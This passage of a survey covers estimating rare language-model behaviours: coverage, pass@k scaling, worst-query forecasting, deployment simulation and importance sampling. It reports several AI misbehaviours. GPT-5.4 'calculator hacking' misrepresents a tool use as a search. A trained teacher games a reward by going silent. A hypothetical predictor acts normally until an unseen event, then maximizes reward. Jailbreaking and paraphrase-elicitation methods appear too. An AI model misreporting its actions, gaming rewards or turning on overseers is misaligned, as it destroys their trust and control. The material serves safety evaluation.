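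Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for reasoning problems, where a model writes out its working before the answer. They define a second profile that compares only the probabilities of the final answers. It is never higher than the first and can be much lower, because many different derivations lead to one answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, leave the target's wording out altogether and ask how often the base model gives any of the best-scoring responses. For a single prompt their measure, *response coverage*, is just 1/p. (They also prove that reinforcement learning can make it exponentially worse, even with a KL penalty.)

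### Longer outputs and hard prompts

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The nodes are arranged in layers, some of them are dead ends, and the prompt lists the connections. The model has to reproduce the path chosen by a teacher program. The program's probabilities are known exactly, so the researchers could compute both KL divergence and coverage.

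In one experiment the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. In 94% of them there was only one valid path, which the models learned quickly. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the teacher chose between them by a rule that depended on whether the numbers of all the usable nodes were odd or even. The models could not learn this rule from the data they had. (In the last 1%, the teacher chose at random among 16 paths.)

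As the path got longer, KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion, while the coverage profile stayed the same. This can happen if the model guesses at each two-way choice in the hard graphs. Each guess adds ln 2 nats, so the divergence on a hard graph is 2.8 nats with 8 layers and 8.3 nats with 24, which raises the average over all prompts. But hard graphs are only 5% of the prompts, so they can never add more than five percentage points to the coverage profile.

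Someone who knew only the KL divergence would have to allow for about exp(KL/ε) draws to bring the error of best-of-n down to ε, and this number grows exponentially with the length of the output. Chen and colleagues found that best-of-n succeeded on the task anyway. On the hard graphs, though, the number of attempts does grow exponentially. Guessing the whole path correctly takes 16 attempts on average with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24. The coverage profile stays low because these prompts are few. For someone who needs the answer to one of them, the 8.3 nats are a better guide to the number of samples than the coverage profile.

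In a second experiment, the two measures moved in opposite directions during training. The data contained two kinds of graph, split 90% to 10%, with opposite rules for choosing the path, and the models could not tell which kind they had been given. In a simplified version, a model that follows each rule half the time has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the teacher. If it shifts to following the common rule 90% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats. But the correct path on the rarer graphs is then a tenth as likely as under the teacher, so Cov_10 rises from zero to 10%. The chance of finding the correct path in ten attempts, averaged over both kinds of graph, drops from 99.9% to 96.5%.

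The trained models followed this pattern. KL divergence kept falling, while coverage improved until about the middle of training and then got worse. Across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the two measures predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage predicted it better with many. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out these effects, so the results show that the effects can occur but don't establish how large they are in a commercial language model.

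KL divergence and the coverage profile can differ without limit. Suppose that one in 10,000 replies in a large body of text shows some behavior, and that someone fits a model to 5,000 of those replies, chosen at random. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 shows the behavior. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the behavior a probability of zero, so the KL divergence of the text from the model is infinite, while the coverage profile is only one in 10,000 for every N. The coverage profile is the sensible measure of how well the model imitates the text, but the infinite KL divergence is correct for someone who wants to see that particular behavior, because no number of samples will produce it.

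### Producing an example and estimating a constant

Often we know a target only up to a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives an important case, which arises when developers train a model to earn a high reward and penalize it for moving away from the base model. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best possible result of such training is

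T(y) = B(y) exp(r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for output y, scaled to the strength of the penalty. The *normalizing constant* Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average of exp(r(y)) over outputs of the base model, so we can estimate it by sampling. If we give each hit a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 0 in place of exp(r(y)), then Z is simply p. Estimating the probability of a behavior is thus a special case of estimating a normalizing constant.

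The number of draws this takes depends on the coverage profile at more than one point. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, define *integrated coverage* as the area under the profile from 0 to M:

ICov_M = ∫₀^M Cov_t dt.

Dividing by M gives the average height of the profile over that range. Let M be the point where this average falls to about ε. Block and Shetty prove that on the order of M/ε draws are enough to estimate Z with a relative error of ε, and that for some targets no method can do so with fewer. Their method splits the draws into groups, averages the weights within each group, and takes the median of those averages, so that a single draw with an extreme weight can distort only its own group's average.

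Block and Shetty show that approximate rejection sampling still needs about M ln(1/ε) draws to produce a single output that passes for the target's when the target is known only up to a constant. Here M is the point at which the profile itself, not its average, has fallen to about ε. The profile never rises as N increases, so its value at M is at most its average up to M. Apart from constants, producing an output is therefore never the harder of the two tasks, and it is usually much easier.

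When the target is the base model's own hits, every density ratio is 1/p, so the profile is 100% up to 1/p and zero beyond. It drops below any ε just past N = 1/p, so producing a hit takes about ln(1/ε)/p draws. Its average height falls to ε only at M = 1/(pε), so estimating p takes about 1/(pε²) draws. Counting hits gives the same two results, but Block and Shetty's result also covers targets whose density ratios vary.

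Estimating Z takes far more draws than sampling from the target, even when nothing is rare. If no output is more than four times as likely under the target as under the base model, about 18 draws are enough to sample from the target to within 1%, but estimating Z to within 1% can take on the order of 10,000. Sampling only requires choosing among a handful of draws by comparing their weights with each other, so Z cancels out. Estimating Z requires a precise average, and the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws.

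### Staying close to a predictor

Developers also use KL divergence to keep training from making a model behave badly. If a behavior is very unlikely under a trusted model, a model that stays close to it should rarely show that behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base model is usually a predictor trained to imitate human text, rather than a model anyone trusts. It gives some probability to things the people it imitates would never do.

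KL divergence does not prevent this, because two distributions can each have a small divergence from a third and still have a large divergence from each other. Suppose the people never take some action, while the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The people's divergence from the predictor is then 0.001 nats. A trained model that behaves exactly like the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

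Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse for an ideal predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives longer programs a lower starting weight. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximizes the reward. Since the event has never happened, all past data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit normal behavior. If the hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write down than normal behavior does, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the weight of normal behavior, however much data there is. A model that follows it then has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the predictor. The bound is not very informative for rewards that are complicated to state, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal predictor is unrealistic.

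Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, in a version without chat training. A trained version of this model played a teacher, and the original model played the student. The teacher earned a reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They built the teacher so that its divergence from the original model over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

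With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier rated empty replies as neutral, so silence reliably received half the maximum reward. The first few silences accounted for most of the divergence. Later ones added little, because the original model also assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the trained teacher better than the original model in only 11% of cases for the 20-nat limit and 15% for the 10-nat limit.

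In longer conversations, empty replies stayed about equally frequent in the 10-nat runs and became more frequent in the 20-nat runs, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of an output rather than the average per token. The total is also what matters for counting samples, since a behavior that adds 10 nats of divergence at the start and none afterwards is equally hard to find in a short reply and a long one.

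Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. They infer that the 10-nat teacher was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text the original model had learned to predict. The data-processing bound supports this inference only if the 10-nat teacher was silent in practically every conversation. If it was silent in half of them, the bound would support the inference only if fewer than one in two billion real conversations had a silent teacher, which is much harder to judge.

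One proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor that never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would, and asks for help when it is unsure. A model's divergence from this predictor is always at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the predictor also limits its divergence from the people. No one yet knows how to build a practical version.

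### When the target is unknown

All these quantities depend on the density ratio, which requires the target's probabilities. Anyone with the weights of a fine-tuned model can compute these. If the target is text written by people, or all good solutions to a problem, there is no way to look up the probability of a given output. Chen and colleagues state that neither KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general for such targets. Developers instead measure *cross-entropy*, the average of ln(1/B(y)) over the target's outputs. This equals the KL divergence plus the target's own entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are and is unknown and often large. Cross-entropy is therefore an upper limit on KL divergence, but for long texts it is usually far too high to give a useful estimate of the number of draws.

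When the target consists of the base model's own samples that show the behavior, measuring KL divergence is the same task as measuring p, so KL divergence is not an easier way to find the number of samples needed.

Published KL figures require care even when both models are available, because many are for a single token. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that one trained model was 1.35 nats from its base at the first token of a reply with thinking switched off, and 0.0064 nats at the first token it generated under the default settings. The sample-size rules use the divergence of the whole output, which is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a first-token figure is only a lower bound.

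Choosing between models by coverage is easier than measuring the coverage of either one. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for picking the checkpoint with the best coverage, which needs example outputs from the target but not their probabilities. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every rival and records the share of examples to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. Each checkpoint is scored by its largest share against any rival, and the lowest score wins. In the experiment with two kinds of graph, this method picked checkpoints that did better with repeated attempts than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

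## What changes when the probability differs from prompt to prompt?

The formulas for seeing a behavior once apply to a single prompt. A test set contains many prompts, each with its own per-sample probability p, and testers usually report the average p. That average determines how many hits to expect in total, but it doesn't show whether they come from all the prompts or only a few.

Suppose a tester has two sets of 1,000 prompts. In the even set, every prompt has p = 1/1,000. In the uneven set, ten prompts have p = 1/10 and the other 990 have p = 1/1,000,000. The average is practically the same. One draw from each prompt gives one hit on average in either set, and the chance of at least one hit is 63% for the even set and 65% for the uneven one. Only repeated draws from the same prompts bring out the difference:

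| Draws per prompt | Prompts with a hit, even set | Prompts with a hit, uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0% |

Half of the prompts in the even set show the behavior after about 700 draws each, compared with about 680,000 draws each in the uneven set. For a given average probability, unevenness can only lower the share of prompts that show the behavior, because more of the occurrences fall on prompts that have already shown it.

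Drawing again from a prompt that gave a hit can distinguish the two sets with little extra sampling. In the even set, the second draw hits with probability 1/1,000. In the uneven set, the first hit almost certainly came from one of the ten easy prompts, so the second draw hits about one time in ten. In general, the probability that the second draw hits is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

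### Why repeated sampling follows a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers to each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@k averaged over problems). On a set of competitive programming problems, this share rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000 for the small model Gemma-2B. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while equal probabilities would have given practically 100%. These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves has a general explanation.

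Brown and colleagues found that many of the curves roughly followed

−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

with a and b fitted to each model and benchmark. Once most problems are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved, so the formula describes an unsolved share that shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. The fit was only approximate, and it was poor for one Llama model on a set of formal proofs.

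A power law is surprising here because no single problem follows one. The chance of failing k times on one problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If a problem has a 20% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, that chance drops to 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, after 10,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Brown and colleagues' data and data from an experiment in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, and only the average across them followed a power law.

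The explanation lies in how many problems have a very small p. Let f(p) be the density of problems at each value of p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is nearly zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the density near zero matters. If the density behaves like C × p^(b−1) there, the integral is approximately C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

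After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the exponent b describes how fast the share of such problems shrinks as k grows. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already reproduced Brown and colleagues' curves by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The fits gave b ≈ 0.35. With that exponent, 45% of the unsolved problems remain unsolved after ten times as many attempts. A benchmark with 20% unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have 9% unsolved after 10,000 and 4% after 100,000.

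Levi also fitted the curves with a model in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated, so 1,000 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. You therefore can't tell from a good fit to the average curve whether difficulty varies or attempts are correlated. But separate draws from a fixed model and prompt are independent, so varying difficulty is the right explanation.

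Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception in the jailbreaking data, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

### Extrapolating pass@k

A power law that fits the measured range is only weak evidence that the same law holds beyond it. Pass@k for large k depends on problems with p near 1/k, and a test with far fewer than k attempts per problem gives almost no information about them. A problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts could have p = 1/10,000 or p = 10^−8. Another 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of solving it in the first case and a 0.01% chance in the second. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem,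 so no curve could be fitted to the results.

The law must also stop holding as the number of samples grows, because a benchmark has a finite number of problems. Once only the hardest problem remains unsolved, the curve becomes exponential. If the model cannot solve some problems, the curve levels off below 100%.

Forecasts therefore rest on an assumption about the shape of the distribution near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems with no successes and choose a distribution that puts the same share of problems below the smallest measurable p. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the curve.

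Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a paper with several of the same authors, found that this method tends to underestimate pass@k for large k. They instead fitted a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems provide little information about pass@k at large k. Using at most about 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 and compared the results with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Their method came closest to the recorded values, but 10,000 attempts are too few to test predictions for problems with p below 1/10,000.

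In the same tests, straight-line regression often predicted pass rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues write this regression as a straight line relating the logarithm of pass@k to the logarithm of k, and any such line that rises eventually passes 100%. Brown and colleagues' formula never exceeds 100%, so the impossible predictions are evidence against the regression rather than against the power law.

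### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test can also miss behaviors that appear in deployment because users send prompts that the testers never tried. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behavior. They try to predict the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries from only m test queries, where m is much smaller than n.

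They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is −3.1 for p = 10^−10, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. The score can take any value, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a linear function of ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the score that one query in n should exceed.

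The assumption is that −ln p shrinks as a power of n, where p is the elicitation probability of the one-in-n query. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, and if it keeps halving, the forecast is 10^−2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with no visible failures would therefore lead to a forecast that one query in 100,000 fails at least one time in ten.

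The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. For a broad class of distributions, the largest value approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot. The theory doesn't establish how many queries are needed for a good approximation. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the highest test scores. They compared it with a simpler forecast, which they call log-normal, that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Normal distributions belong to the same broad class, so the theory alone gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

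In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The experiment measured how likely four models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal forecast. They came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. They underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast, and an underestimate gives false reassurance.

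With an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and 72% of forecasts within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The error did not rise steadily with the size of the deployment, although Jones and colleagues write that it did. For deployments of 90,000 queries, there was only enough data for one trial per combination of topic and model.

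The worst query matters most if someone can find it and reuse it. For ordinary use, Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one reply shows the behavior when each of n queries gets one reply. This risk can be high even when every elicitation probability is low. They used 1,000 test queries to forecast it for up to 500,000 queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal forecast.

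Most of these results concern a fixed sentence, but a smaller experiment used 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in each reply. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is not comparable to the error for fixed sentences because the worst queries here had large probabilities. The average absolute error was 17 percentage points, enough to turn a true 50% into a forecast of 33% or 67%.

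### The prompts matter as well as the model

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, extrapolation can fail if the worst queries are of a rare kind. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 90,000 contains nine on average. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries, and extending the line through them doesn't account for the trick.

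*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It measured how likely each of eleven open models was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, whereas Jones and colleagues found that it tended to be too high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* attributes their result partly to how they draw the line. They plot the highest of 1,000 test scores as if one query in 1,001 exceeded it, but on a logarithmic scale the true fraction is on average smaller, so the forecast tends to come out too high. On the toxic prompts, something outweighed this tendency, perhaps because real prompts are more varied than 100,000 answers to a single instruction.

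This raises a more basic doubt, which is that the scaling law may describe the set of prompts more than the model. Each point on the line is a different prompt, so the slope depends on how prompts of different strength are distributed in the set. Another set could give the same model a different slope. An experiment by Jones and colleagues illustrates this. They had two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, write queries to elicit the same harmful outputs. In one example, the highest probability rose faster with the number of queries when Sonnet wrote them. (The experiment tested whether forecasts could show which writer to spend a fixed budget on. They picked the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.)

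The spread of probabilities across prompts also depends on the model. Llama 3 8B Instruct lacked the tail of hard prompts that other models showed on the same jailbreaking benchmark, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* changed the shape of a model's tail by fine-tuning. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, therefore treat the probability of an extreme behavior as a property of both the model and a stated distribution of prompts. They measured how often prompts led twelve models to produce extremely long replies, and ten of those models to repeat themselves endlessly. The results varied substantially with the model and with how the prompts were generated.

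A forecast's success on one collection of prompts is thus limited evidence that it will succeed on another. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-case risk well when they randomly split 7,725 prompts into a test set and a deployment set. But the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request appeared in both sets.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can get representative prompts by reusing ones that people have already sent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this at OpenAI by taking conversations with an existing model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. The researchers use the share of replies with each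 kind of misbehavior to forecast how often it will occur after release, then compare the forecast with the actual rate.

Since each conversation gets one new reply, the result is p averaged over real use. This average is the right quantity for predicting the total number of incidents, however much p varies between conversations. It doesn't show whether the incidents come from a few conversations that nearly always go wrong or from many that rarely do. Finding that out would require sampling several replies to the same conversations.

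OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 categories that changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

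The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Chance cannot explain the difference, because in the roughly 200,000 conversations behind the forecast, the first rate amounts to three or four cases and the second to about 70. Most of the large errors remained when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' prompts between two releases caused much less error than one might expect, although these were successive versions of the same product.

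The method becomes less precise when behaviors are rare. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average, but ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would contain 12,500 a day.

Finding a kind of misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for takes more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. A behavior has a 99.5% chance of occurring that often if it occurs about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 conversations. They found no new kind, which supports an upper limit of about one in 35,000 conversations if their assumption holds.

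A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. They point out that this would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability of the model if no prompt in the old conversations calls on that ability.

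## Can a rare behavior's probability be estimated without waiting for it to appear?

Counting can estimate a behavior's probability p only once the behavior appears, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/p. Importance sampling can avoid this wait by sampling from a *proposal*, a distribution in which the behavior is common. For a language model, the proposal is usually an altered version of the same model. Each sample that shows the behavior then gets a *weight*, which is the sample's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the proposal.

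The example of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin shows how many samples can be saved. Only about 1.9 × 10^13 of the 2^100 possible sequences have that many heads, so plain sampling would take about 6.5 × 10^16 rounds of 100 tosses, on average, to produce one.

If we toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time instead, 58% of rounds are hits. A sequence with exactly 90 heads has a weight of

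0.5^100 / (0.9^90 × 0.1^10) = 1.04 × 10^−16,

and each further head divides the weight by nine. With ten rounds, the estimate is within a factor of three of the truth about three times in four. With 1,000 rounds, its relative error is about 7%, which would take plain sampling 10^19 rounds. The exp(KL) rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis puts the threshold at about five rounds but leaves open what happens within a constant factor of it, a gap that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes with a necessary and sufficient condition.

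Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. If a share r of the proposal's draws are hits, then

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the base model's hits from the proposal's hits. The first term is large when the proposal rarely hits. The second is large when the proposal produces hits in the wrong proportions. Plain sampling has r = p and χ² = 0, which gives the familiar 1/√(np) for small p. For the 90% coin, the two terms are 0.7 and 4.4, so most of the error already comes from uneven weights.

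A proposal that hits more often can therefore give much worse estimates. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time reaches 90 heads in practically every round. But 89% of the fair coin's hits have exactly 90 heads, and the 99% coin produces exactly 90 only once in 14 million rounds. As a result, more than half of all runs of 1,000 rounds give an estimate at least 100,000 times too low. Checking the weights would raise suspicion here, because a few rounds usually account for nearly all of the total.

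### Long texts and missed routes

The weight of a reply is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose each token's ratio is typically off by 10% in one direction or the other, independently of the others. The weights then vary by a factor of about 6 in either direction after 300 tokens, and about 24 after 1,000. A common measure of the lost information is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, 1,000 hits of 300 tokens are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, and 1,000 hits of 1,000 tokens are less informative than one.

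A proposal can also miss one of the ways in which the behavior occurs. Suppose a model reveals a password in plain text in one reply in a million and spelled backwards in nine replies in a million, so p is 1 in 100,000. An altered version reveals the password in plain text half the time, but spells it backwards no more often than before. In 1,000 draws, a tester gets about 500 plain-text hits, each with a weight of two in a million. The resulting estimate is about one in a million, which is ten times too low, yet its apparent error is only 3%. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because all the weights are equal.

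A backwards password turns up in about one run in 110. It has a weight of 1, so the estimate rises to one in a thousand, which is a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is correct, as the theory predicts, but 99% of testers would very confidently report the wrong number.

If the proposal can produce every hit that the base model can, the estimate is right on average. Since it is also never negative, it can exceed 20 times the true value of p at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on p with 95% confidence, however poor the proposal is otherwise. No similar rule gives an upper limit, which safety testing usually needs to show that a behavior is rare enough. An upper limit requires either plain draws from the base model, with the 3/n rule, or an argument that the proposal covers every important route.

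### Small models and random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early comparison of methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice. They fed random strings, such as unconnected English words or fragments of Python code, to tiny models with one, two or four layers. The models ran at temperature 0, so the randomness came only from the input.

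The researchers picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 for each model and each of eight kinds of input. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is too few to see most of these tokens even once. The reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion random inputs, which would produce each of the rarest tokens only about four times.

Two of the methods were importance samplers that favored input tokens likely to make the target token more probable. One, which treated each input position separately, did better on the smaller models. The other, which changed one token at a time while taking the rest of the input into account, did better on the larger ones. Both did better than the two methods that don't involve searching for an input that produces the target token, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*.

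The better of those two methods records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, for many random inputs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. Tens of thousands of real states then give billions of synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This approach gave weaker results than importance sampling, but ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this work, is more interested in it because it could still work when nobody can find an example of the behavior, as with the hash function.

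Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer worried about one particular token could simply block it.

### Harmful replies to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies. They first had five small open models generate 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, and a separate model judged each reply.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws |
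|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more.

With so many draws, even a very reliable judge could have produced some of these hits by mistake. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of Olmo's harmless replies, it would have flagged at least one reply for 63% of requests, far more than the 17.9% observed. Its error rate on Olmo's replies was therefore at most about one in 50,000, assuming that the rate was similar across requests. It could have been higher on the other models' replies.

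The proposal is a *steered* version of each model, with its internal activations adjusted to make harmful replies more common. Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One blends the two models' probabilities at every token. The other switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is exactly 1 for every token, so the weight depends only on the opening of the reply and stops deteriorating with length.

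Angell and colleagues choose the settings that minimize the KL divergence of the base model's harmful replies from the proposal. The exponential of this divergence sets the sample size for rare behaviors. They cannot draw the base model's harmful replies directly, so they sample from a random mixture of settings and reweight the harmful replies they get. This lets them score every combination of settings from one set of samples. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same proposal for the rest.

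With 1,000 draws per request from the proposal, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 draws of the original model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. They found similar reductions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, using two models and 20 innocuous prompts for each trait. The method helped more when the behavior was rarer.

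The check is weak for the rarest behaviors it covers, and it doesn't cover probabilities below 10^−4. A behavior with probability 10^−4 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues left out requests where the behavior never appeared in the reference sample, so the reference values for the remaining rare cases are too high on average.

This matters for their most striking result, that rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase each request 25 times, with no attempt to make it more effective. Grok-3 refused four requests about biological threats. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability was 9 × 10^−7 with the original wording and 19% with the most effective paraphrase. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2 × 10^−4 to 45%.

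The high estimates are reliable, because plain sampling from the most effective paraphrases soon produced harmful replies. The low estimates are less certain. One is as small as 5 × 10^−12, but if the steered model's samples missed the kind of harmful reply the original model usually gives, the true probability could be much higher and the effect of rewording smaller. For another model, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, which means only that the samples drawn from the proposal included no harmful replies.

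The method requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used for most outside testing of commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations, but each importance weight would then be a product over far more tokens.

### Training a proposal

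Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal, using a method called Iterative Unalignment. They repeatedly sample outputs from the current proposal and adjust its parameters to raise a score of how close the outputs are to the behavior. A separate yes-or-no test decides what counts as a hit, so the score doesn't have to define the behavior. A penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, summed over tokens, keeps the proposal from concentrating on a few easy hits. The penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size is below a target and weaker when it is above the target.

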